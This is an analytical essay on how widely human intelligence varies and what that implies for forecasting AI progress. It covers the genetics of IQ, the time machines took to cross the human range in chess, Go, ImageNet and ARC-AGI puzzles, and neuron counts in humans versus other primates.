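At age 4, the association between protein-shortening mutations and lower IQ was 3.9 times stronger at the 5th percentile of IQ than at the 95th. By age 16, the association had weakened and this difference had disappeared. Malawsky and colleagues suggest that some children recover from early health problems, and that the developing brain may compensate for a fault in a single gene.

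The share of variance understates the effect in IQ points, because variance is measured in squared units. Even so, if these rare faults were the only reason people differed, the standard deviation of IQ at age 4 would be about 1.8 points (√0.014 × 15) instead of 15, and someone like Einstein would hardly stand out.

Mutation-selection balance helps explain why the worst faults contribute so little. Doubling *hs*, the reduction in a carrier's fitness, halves a fault's frequency, so the most harmful faults are also the rarest. Malawsky and colleagues estimated that inherited faults in the most sensitive genes explained 3.5 times as much variance as new ones. At balance, new mutations make up a fraction *hs* of all faulty copies. If each fault does the same harm, the estimate implies an *hs* of about 0.22, which in the worked example gives each person about half a fault instead of ten. The true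 *hs* is probably lower, since Malawsky and colleagues think they overestimated the share of new mutations.

### What whole genomes add

More than 97% of the human genome does not code for proteins, and harmful changes can occur there too. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank members of European ancestry who were not closely related. The method tests whether people who share slightly more DNA are also more alike in a trait. It estimated the heritability of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, at 0.33, while a comparison of relatives in the same database gave 0.41.

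In the study, a variant is rare if it makes up less than 1% of the copies in the population. Rare variants accounted for about 43% of the heritability of educational attainment, the largest share for any of the 34 traits. Their share for fluid intelligence must therefore be smaller, so they explain less than about 14% of the variance in scores. On their own, they would produce a standard deviation of at most 5.6 IQ points. Some of these variants are probably harmless or even helpful, so the harmful ones contribute even less.

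Common variants explain more, an estimated 22% of the variance in measured scores according to van den Berg and colleagues. That is about two thirds of the heritability that Wainschtein and colleagues found, but the split is approximate because the two studies used different methods.

Wainschtein and colleagues left out variants with frequencies below one in 10,000, which should include many of the most harmful mutations. A secondary analysis that included them changed the heritability estimates by about 6% on average across traits, though methods for such rare variants are still unreliable. The results for intelligence and education also needed a correction for birthplace. People from the same part of Britain tend to have similar ancestry and surroundings, so without the correction the heritability estimates included some of the effect of place.

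Studies of twins and siblings give higher figures for general intelligence, between 0.6 and 0.8 according to van den Berg and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from noise in the UK Biobank test, which has only 13 or 14 questions. When people take it twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.6. A rough adjustment for this noise raises the whole-genome figure from 0.33 to about 0.55.

Relatives' shared environment may explain the remaining gap. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that estimates from relatives include an unknown amount of environmental influence, and that three more careful methods put heritability near 30% on average across many traits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides accept that the whole-genome study ended the debate but disagree about what it showed. Grace's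 argument does not depend on which side is right, because a higher heritability estimate would not show that rare faults account for the difference.

### If most of the genetic difference comes from common variants

*The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* notes that thousands of common variants are associated with intelligence and education, and that each typically accounts for 0.01% to 0.02% of the variance. If half of all copies of a gene have a variant that accounts for 0.02%, each copy of the variant corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 IQ points.

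Selection has little influence on effects this small. Mutation-selection balance ignores chance, which is reasonable when a fault reduces its carrier's average number of children by 1%. When the reduction is 0.001%, chance matters more than selection, and a slightly harmful variant can become common. Sequences and Consequences' *Is missing heritability actually missing?* calculates that with a reduction that small, only about 1% of the heritability would come from variants with frequencies below 0.5%. Rare variants become important when the reduction exceeds about 0.1%, and typical variants that affect brain traits have a far smaller effect on the number of children.

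This changes Grace's picture of the genius, though the genius still has the same design as everyone else. Suppose that 5,000 genes each come in a better and a worse version, equally common and equal in effect. The average person has 5,000 better copies out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so a person three standard deviations above the average has 5,150. Nobody comes close to having all 10,000. Yudkowsky imagined Einstein with a dozen lucky variants, but in this example Einstein would have a slight surplus of better copies spread over thousands of genes.

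It also makes Grace's exception relevant, because these variants behave more like narrow pipes than like holes. For each one, the population already contains a version that works slightly better. Someone who could edit a human brain's design could therefore make many small improvements, and a person with all 10,000 better versions would be 100 standard deviations above the average. Slate Star Codex reports that Stephen Hsu reached the same figure for a kind of genetic engineering "carried to its logical conclusion". The calculation supports a reader's suggestion to Grace that the range of intelligence possible for a given design may be much wider than the human range.

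But the calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the observed range. Even the ablest people have only slightly more than half of the settings at their best. A brain with all of them at their best might fail for reasons we can't observe in any existing brain, just as widening every fuel pipe in a rocket car might blow it up even if widening one makes it faster.

Such a list would also be of little use to AI developers, who do not have the human design. Common variants are therefore some evidence that adjusting a finished design can improve it a great deal, but not that such a design is easy to reach.

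### Schooling and surroundings

The kinds of genetic differences that Wainschtein and colleagues measured explain about a third of the variance in fluid intelligence scores. If the scores they used were as noisy as repeated tests suggest, good days, bad days and lucky guesses explain about another 40%. That leaves roughly a quarter for upbringing, schooling, illness, chance differences in brain growth and any genetic effects that the method missed.

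Malawsky and colleagues found that a child's IQ was associated about as strongly with the parents' education as with the child's own polygenic index for education, a score that adds up the effects of many common variants. This does not prove that educated parents raise their children's scores, since parents who stayed longer in education may differ from others in many ways.

These studies cannot show how much schooling matters in total, because nearly all their participants grew up in Britain and went to school. Lessons that raised everyone's score by the same amount would add nothing to the variance. One reader of Slate Star Codex illustrated this with Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Nobody would say that a newborn has worse hardware than an ordinary adult, but the adult does far better on the test because the adult has learned to see, while the newborn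 cannot even tell the shapes apart.

The effects of genes and surroundings can also be hard to separate. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* describes children in well-off homes who have the resources to develop an interest such as chess and can find others who like it as much as they do. Heritability estimates rise in such surroundings even though relatives share no more genes than before. A gene that makes a child slightly fonder of chess may then seem to have a large effect on skill, even though most of that skill came from years of practice.

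A difference in training is still a difference in execution. The genetic evidence weakens the premise that rare harmful mutations alone could make people differ as widely as they do, but it does not make *p* low, because common variants, schooling, practice and illness would produce wide variation even if intelligence were very hard to improve. The variation therefore remains weak evidence that intelligence is easy to improve.

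### Alexander's objection and his wider human range

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, took up Grace's argument in 2017 to try to reconcile Yudkowsky's scale, on which all humans are close together, with AI Impacts' finding that computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to world-class human play in several games. He usually likes explanations based on mutational load, the harmful mutations that people carry, but thought this one left too much unexplained. Whatever causes the differences between people, the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. An AI that improved steadily should therefore spend most of its time below the human range and very little inside it.

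Anna Salamon's distinction between design effort and performance weakens this objection. The mouse is much further away in design effort, but Grace never denied that. It is less obvious that the mouse is much further away in performance, and Alexander himself came to doubt it.

Before that, Alexander tried two other explanations. One was that people play chess with brains built for something else. He imagined a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a block-building game. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using the brain in this roundabout way, which would put the bottom of the human range close to the worst possible play. But driving relies on skills that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects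 and moving around them, and in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had still stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

His other possible explanation was that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and so come out near the human level on average. He thought this was true, but if the human range is narrow, it is odd that so many averages fall inside it.

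Alexander therefore considered that the range of human intelligence might be vast. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutational load could then again help explain human differences, because if the human design is capable of 200, a copy with many faults could lose three quarters of its ability and still score 50, well above any chimpanzee.

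Alexander's evidence for such a scale is thin, as he was aware. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains is therefore 450, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. But volume is a poor guide to ability, and heavier human brains do not reliably have more neurons. Alexander also tried the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human when measured as a ratio (five times against three), but smaller when measured as a difference (2 points against 5).

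He found some encouragement in whales, which account for most of the variation in body size among animals. Their ancestors evolved a way of life that rewarded size and a body that could grow, and whales became enormous within a few million years. Humans might be a similar case for intelligence.

A vast range in human intelligence has two opposite implications for AI. If progress is linear, an AI that takes five years to reach the level of a chimpanzee could need fifty more to overtake Einstein. People would then live for decades with machines cleverer than some humans but not others. But a vast range also means that evolution raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that a mind with enough general intelligence can become far more capable just by receiving more of the same inputs. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy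 to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that the AI of 2017 did not look like this, since each better chess engine took a lot of work, but thought that AI might start to improve this way after reaching some critical mass.

We can't tell from the width of the range which of these outcomes is more likely. The slow forecast assumes that engineers gain the same number of points every year. The fast one assumes that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly by an increase in size, which engineers could repeat with more hardware. If evolution had to add a new mechanism instead, engineers would have to find that mechanism, or another that does the same work, before more hardware could have the same effect.

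## From chess to language models: how long machines took to cross the human range

If AI crosses the human range "in a blink", past crossings should have been short. Machines have gone from beginner to expert level at several tasks since the 1950s, and AI Impacts has tried to date these crossings. For each task, it looked for the first machine that did as well as an untrained person and the first that matched or beat the best people.

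The prediction also implies that a machine should take much longer to reach the human range than to cross it, because the weakest human would be far above zero ability but close to the strongest. The table therefore gives both times. The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on a question from AI Impacts.

| Task | Years from first attempt to start of crossing | Start | End | Years to cross |
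|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | under 10 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | under 19 | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Limit poker | over 14 | 1997, above average | 2015 | 18 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | about 0 | 1996, just below expert | 2016 | "around ten", but 20 by the dates |
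| ImageNet picture labelling | over 14 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Only picture labelling clearly fits the prediction. In chess, draughts, Go and StarCraft, machines spent far more time inside the human range than below it.

This may be because only humans play chess. Any program that can follow the rules is already competing with human beginners, so there is almost no level of play below theirs. Animals, by contrast, were recognising objects for hundreds of millions of years before there were people. A commenter in *Discussion*, a forum thread on how widely human abilities vary, suspects that people will seem to differ more in ability at purely human activities, such as programming, than at ones other animals share, such as navigating a maze.

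### Where the clock starts

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. Someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners are rated about 800 and average players about 1500. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957, with a machine rated about 800. That figure comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to give a source for it. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. It doesn't end with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 because the weaker player can win a single match.

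*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with the first yearly list of computer ratings, from 1984, when the top machine had 1631 points, slightly above the average player. By 2005, 21 years later, a program had passed the best humans. Getting from a beginner's level to that point took 49 years, more than half of which were spent reaching an ordinary player's level.

Judging by the ratings, machines did not slow down as they approached the best humans, and they kept improving at a roughly similar rate afterwards. They gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, about 58 a year from 1984 until they passed Kasparov's rating, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3558. These figures are approximate, since the early rating is doubtful and machines get their ratings mostly by playing other machines.

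AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives a rise in IBM's share price as part of its evidence that a 1956 program played at least as well as a beginner. The price reportedly rose fifteen points after IBM showed the program to its shareholders, which the paper treats as a weak sign. The paper's end point for crossing the human range is a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook never won a match against him.

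The starting date for Go is an informed guess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on estimates from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The end date is firmer. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a new version that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. Slate Star Codex points out that Go programs took only six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion.

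The start and end dates for StarCraft, a video game of war and resource management, are both disputable. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game, who thought a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. The crossing ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, but that match was in the sequel, StarCraft II. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa considers this complaint mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). In 2019 DeepMind said that a new version could defeat 99.8% of human players, which still left a few people ahead of it, according to Fortune's *Artificial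 intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

The medical case, diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye) from photographs, starts near expert level. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of the cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of the healthy eyes. Ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%, so the program was already better than they were at finding the disease, though it raised more false alarms. Twenty years later, a Google program reached 97.5% and 93.4%. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says the crossing took "around ten years", which doesn't match her own dates. Either figure covers only the last part of the human range, from nearly expert to slightly better than expert.

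ImageNet is a large collection of pictures sorted into categories. In the version of the task that AI Impacts used, a person or program makes five guesses about each picture and gets it right if any of them is correct. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) based the untrained human level on the researchers themselves and a few friends. These five people got between 11% and 26% of the pictures wrong, with a median of 19%. The trained level came from the better of two people who had practised, who got 5.1% wrong. AlexNet beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another program beat the trained level in 2015 with 4.5%.

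The crossing would have started in 2011, when the winning program got 26% wrong, if the weakest of the five friends had set the standard, and after 2012 if the best had. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as the average human level. It defines a beginner as someone with about twice that rate and superhuman performance as half of it, which puts the crossing between 2013 and 2017. The two accounts agree that the crossing took only a few years, but they define the human range very differently.

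### Why a chess program may be a poor guide

Part of each crossing time was a wait for faster computers. The chess machine of 1984 had a 4 MHz processor, and the program that passed human level in 2005 ran on a 1,200 MHz processor, 300 times as fast. A developer who had the later chip in 1984 might have needed much less than 21 years. The histories therefore don't separate design effort from time spent waiting for hardware.

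Even specialists found it hard to judge how much design effort remained. In 2002 the developers of a poker program concluded that a machine would almost certainly have to model each opponent's habits to surpass all humans. Five years later their university's next program, Polaris, beat a team of six professionals without full opponent modelling. It switched to whichever of several ready-made strategies was doing best.

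The human range may also be unusually wide in games, because the gap between a beginner and a chess master includes years of training. AI Impacts suggests that training may affect general intelligence less, which would make the human range narrower and the crossing faster. It also notes that the cases it knows most about are board games. In its other example, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, machines took two or three years, but only to get from the level of a weaker champion to past the best one. AI Impacts guesses that the full crossing would have taken at least ten years.

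The newer results are a better test because they come largely from general-purpose language models. A single change to a general system's training could improve it at many tasks, whereas a program that plays only Go improves only at Go.

### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems a year for secondary-school students, each worth seven points. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The systems were specialised for mathematics, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them. They took up to three days on some problems, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Two well-known mathematicians marked the answers for the company, so the result was not official.

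A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores of 35 from language models that read and answered the problems in ordinary English within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers at the company's request, so its gold was the company's own claim, though it published the solutions for anyone to check. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which a few of the students solved.

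The step from silver to gold is a small part of the human range. The contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and most adults would score close to zero. By 2026 the companies were making claims about research. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. If this is right, the model has done something that few professional mathematicians have, although that doesn't make it a better mathematician than they are in every way.

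### Puzzles that people find easy

Olympiad problems are hard for nearly everyone, whereas the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began, use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People averaged 60%. The best score by a model rose from 3% in May 2025 to above 70% in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 90.4%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also scored above 90%.

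Models therefore went from scoring almost nothing to beating the average person in about nine months. This is not a full crossing of the human range, because if people average 60%, some must score much higher, and a few may still beat 90%.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved every game, while no leading model scored even 1%. The scoring heavily penalizes extra actions. For each level, testers take the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divide it by the number the AI used, and square the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where that player took 10 gets 1%. A person who finished every level but needed 50%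 more actions than that player would score only 44%.

Even so, scores rose quickly. Alberto lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model on its standard test set-up.

A score can depend heavily on the test set-up, which makes it hard to date when a machine crossed the human range. In the official ARC-AGI-3 test, the set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in that test, but 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Both tests used the same trained network, so the difference came from how the model was run.

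Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format was published. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In games with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in games that combined rules in less familiar ways, it did worse than Opus 4.8. The designer of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

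The ARC results also reflect a selection effect, because each test consists of tasks chosen to be easy for people and hard for current models. Models therefore start near zero, and once the test is famous, companies work hard to raise their scores. A six-month crossing under these conditions shows that a determined developer can cross the human range on such puzzles quickly, but it doesn't show how long the crossing takes on tasks that nobody has singled out.

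### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the gap was still less than 7% (about five years) of AI's 75-year journey. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

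The 7% is a share of the time, and the share of the work may be much larger. If the effort going into AI grew by 10% a year for 75 years, the last five years would account for 38% of the total. At 20% a year, they would account for 60%. These growth rates are only illustrations, but AI research has clearly grown a great deal since the 1950s, so the human range probably takes up a larger share of the design effort than Yudkowsky's percentage. AI also hasn't finished crossing that range, since no AI was as good as Einstein at physics in 2025.

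Yudkowsky's post led to an argument about what he had conceded. Adam Scholl took the original scale to be about the space above humans. He thought the differences we know, between people or between people and animals, tell us little about how much intelligence is possible, and that recent AI had not changed this. A participant who had called the scale an obvious mistake then withdrew the criticism as sloppy. Yudkowsky told him he didn't need to, because Yudkowsky had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and had not been talking about the space above humans.

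The claim about speed was wrong by its author's own account, but the discussion did not dispute that there is room for intelligence above Einstein's level. How wrong the claim about speed was depends on what people had expected. Some participants remembered predictions of days, weeks or months. In his earlier debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had spoken of weeks or hours, but he meant a later stage in which AI capability suddenly explodes. Others in the discussion pointed out that this has not happened yet. Several also said that five years could look quick to a historian.

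Yudkowsky also pointed out that his peers had made few clear bets against him, and that he had won one of them, about the Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. The bet was also only about when AI would reach one high level of ability. A program could reach that level early after spending years moving up from the bottom of the human range, so Yudkowsky could win the bet and still be wrong about the distance between the bottom and the top.

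### Why the crossing took years

The simplest explanation is that people differ enormously in ability. The highest chess rating AI Impacts found for a person is 2882, about 2,080 rating points above a beginner's. By the Elo formula, the best player should score roughly 160,000 points in games for each one the beginner scores. AI Impacts also mentions a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Its other example is the Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100.

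A commenter in *Discussion* doubts that such ratios measure intelligence. He thinks the physical limits on brains rule out more than about a tenfold difference between people, and he finds even a twofold difference hard to believe. The two views can be reconciled, because small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If one player avoids a mistake on 99% of moves and another on 95%, the first will get through 40 moves without a mistake 67% of the time and the second only 13%. People who think almost equally well could therefore achieve very different results. This gap in results matters for AI developers too, since they still have to gain those last few percentage points of reliability.

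A wide range can't be the whole explanation, because some crossings were short. One participant in the 2025 exchange attributed the pattern in language models to imitation. A model learns from human text, so within months of training it goes from gibberish to something close to human writing. To improve further, it needs better examples. Ordinary people's writing is easy to collect from the internet, but there are few records of how the most capable people think. The model would therefore reach the human range quickly and then slow down, even if people differed little in ability.

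Another participant objected that progress had not slowed. Measures such as the length of tasks models can complete had risen steadily, and if anything faster in recent years. The two disagreed partly because the first was timing a single training run, which passes through everything below the human level in months, while the second was comparing successive models over several years. But the objection still counts against the idea that models get stuck once they have learned what people can teach them.

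Games show the limits of the imitation theory more clearly. The chess programs of the 1950s to the 1990s did not learn from human text, and they took decades to cross the human range. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself, and it was better than all earlier versions. Human examples don't limit how good a program can get when it can check whether it has succeeded, as it can in games and some mathematics. Imitation is a good explanation of why language models reached the human range so quickly, but a weaker one of why they needed years to get through it.

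A related proposal is that language models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. More knowledge raises performance slowly, so a system that relies on it will also cross the human range slowly. The evidence is that a person improves far more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than an AI does. A critic replied that developers have had no reason to make their programs learn from fewer games, because the programs can easily generate more by playing themselves, and that their game-playing networks are small. The dispute is unsettled.

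Uneven ability explains more of the record. Suppose we measure general ability by the average over ten tasks, and an AI takes a year to cross the human range on each task, one task after another. The average then takes ten years to cross the range. Picture labelling in 2012–2015 and the ARC puzzles in 2025–2026 look like fast crossings, a decade apart. So Yudkowsky could have been roughly right about how fast AI crosses the human range on many single abilities, but wrong about general ability.

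No one can give a single date for when machines crossed the human range. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that there is no principled way to decide how much each task should count towards general intelligence. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable set might give a very different score. Language models already beat the human average on IQ tests, but hardly anyone concludes from this alone that they are generally as intelligent as people. A single scale may still be good enough for some forecasts. One participant in a discussion of this problem expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If that happened, the order in which AI overtook humans on different tasks would matter little.

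Finally, the prediction may not have been tested yet. If language models are fundamentally different from brains, they may match the village idiot's scores without having a similar mind, and we could learn little from their progress about a machine that worked as brains do. One defender of the scale still expects such a machine to cross the human range about as fast as the original chart suggests. By a stricter standard, AI had barely entered the human range at the time of the exchange. Another participant doubted that it could fully replace even the least capable members of many professions, though therapy and tutoring were possible exceptions.

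This defence preserves the prediction but makes it much less useful. People appealed to the shared design of human brains to forecast AI in general. If the forecast applies only to machines that work like brains, it gives no timetable for the systems that companies are building now. Anyone who still expects a sudden crossing needs a separate argument that a brain-like machine is on the way.

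## Chimpanzees and humans: a bigger brain or a new kind of brain

On Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, the long step is from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. Humans and chimpanzees have not interbred for millions of years, so humans could have a whole mechanism that chimpanzees lack. But in 1871 Charles Darwin called the difference between human and animal minds "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject this view in *Darwin's mistake*.

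Modern researchers who side with Darwin think the human brain is mostly an enlarged ape brain. Their opponents point to some mental operation that only humans can perform. Others think human abilities depend less on the brain than on the knowledge each generation passes to the next. AI forecasters have drawn on all three views, because the rise of humans is the only known case of a species acquiring science and technology.

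### What a dissolved brain can show

The best evidence for the bigger-brain view comes from counting cells. Neurons are unevenly packed, so a count from one thin slice is a poor guide to the whole brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, working with Roberto Lent, avoided this problem by dissolving the brain. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the procedure. Detergent breaks up the tissue but leaves each cell's nucleus whole, and shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. A researcher stains a few small samples, counts the nuclei under a microscope and scales the count up to the full volume. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, to show what share of the nuclei came from neurons. For example, if 500 millilitres of liquid hold 340 million nuclei per millilitre, the brain had 170 billion cells. If half of the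 nuclei carry NeuN, 85 billion of those cells were neurons.

The method gave the well-known human average of 86 billion neurons. Because that figure rests on four men's brains, Goriely calculates that the true average for men could be between 73 and 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure but advised caution in using it. Yet his own laboratory had produced the lower of the two sets of counts, which averaged 67 billion.

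The comparison with apes holds despite this uncertainty. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. If humans have 86 billion, that implies about 29 billion for those apes. Even with 67 billion, humans would have more than twice as many.

Herculano-Houzel's main finding is that the number of neurons rises more with brain size in primates than in rodents. Among the primates she first measured, a brain 11 times larger had about 10 times as many neurons. Rodent brains grow in size faster than in neurons, because their cells are less densely packed in larger brains. According to a paper that Bownds (2007) quotes, a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons, roughly the human number, would weigh more than 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tons. A human brain weighs about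 1.5 kilograms, close to what the primate rule predicts for its number of neurons. Azevedo (2009) therefore describes humans, in terms of their brain cells, as "just scaled-up, large primates".

Other measurements support the same conclusion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, is normal for a primate. A 2016 study covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) found no relative increase in the number of neurons in the prefrontal region, which many people had considered the seat of human reasoning. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026) found that humans and chimpanzees have similar proportions of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

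Elephants show why the location of neurons matters. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the brain had about six billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex alone. In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) concludes that our advantage is having more cortical neurons than any other species.

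Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) note in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* that counts from brain slices have suggested some whales and dolphins have more cortical neurons than humans. But counts from dissolved brains of related hoofed animals imply that even the largest whale brain has no more than a few billion. If the higher counts are right, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain why humans build complex tools and whales do not.

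Human brains differ somewhat from chimpanzee brains in composition as well as size. Our brains are about three times as large as theirs but have only twice as many cortical neurons, according to *Are Oligodendrocytes the Culprits or Victims in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025). Our cortex is therefore less densely packed with neurons, and much of the extra volume consists of other cells, including those that insulate nerve fibres so that signals travel faster.

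The method also destroys the brain's wiring, and a larger sample would not solve this. Two brains with the same number of neurons but different circuits would look the same once dissolved. The cell counts therefore show that humans have more of the same parts, but cannot show whether those parts are connected in a new way. Neurons can also differ in shape. *Of mice and men* (2025) finds that the branching fibres through which neurons receive signals differ in structure between humans and mice, though this does not show how humans differ from chimpanzees.

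### From more memory to new abilities

Having more neurons explains human abilities only if it can produce language, mathematics and our other skills. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that it can. By information capacity they mean how much information a brain can store, and pass between its systems, in a given time. They reject what they call silver-bullet theories, in which a single specialised ability made us human. Each of these theories is based on a different ability, and it is not obvious how one ability would explain the others, such as how a special talent for grammar would help people make tools.

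They predict that humans will beat other primates even at simple tasks unrelated to language or social life. Their review contains many examples.

| Task | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd one out of three objects, trials needed to reach 90% correct | 203 at ages 3–5, 96 at age 6 | 2,208 for chimpanzees, 3,508 for monkeys |
| Telling sequences apart, trials needed to reach 90% correct | 30 | 400 for macaques |
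| Tapping out a remembered sequence of locations | above chance up to six items | consistently above chance only at three or four, for baboons |
| Recalling where six numerals flashed on a screen | 80% correct | 65% for chimpanzees, after a year's practice |

Chimpanzees matched people with five numerals but fell behind with six, even though they had practised four times a week for a year. This result contradicts the popular belief that chimpanzees have better working memory than people do.

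A small difference in memory capacity can make a whole class of patterns impossible to detect. Noticing that the pair AB repeats in A, B, A, B requires holding four items in memory, because no pair repeats in the first three. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that can produce a sequence. For the sequence *abbabbabb*, the rule "write *abb* three times" is shorter than the sequence and can be used to predict how it will continue. When a sequence is very short, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can only memorise it. The model began to find useful rules when its memory could hold more than four or five items.

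They also appeal to a theorem that a computer can recognise only regular patterns if its memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer. Regular patterns are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. "Some *a*s followed by some *b*s" is regular, but requiring the same number of each makes the pattern no longer regular, because the machine must then keep a count that has no upper limit. A computer with a little more memory can recognise patterns like this second one.

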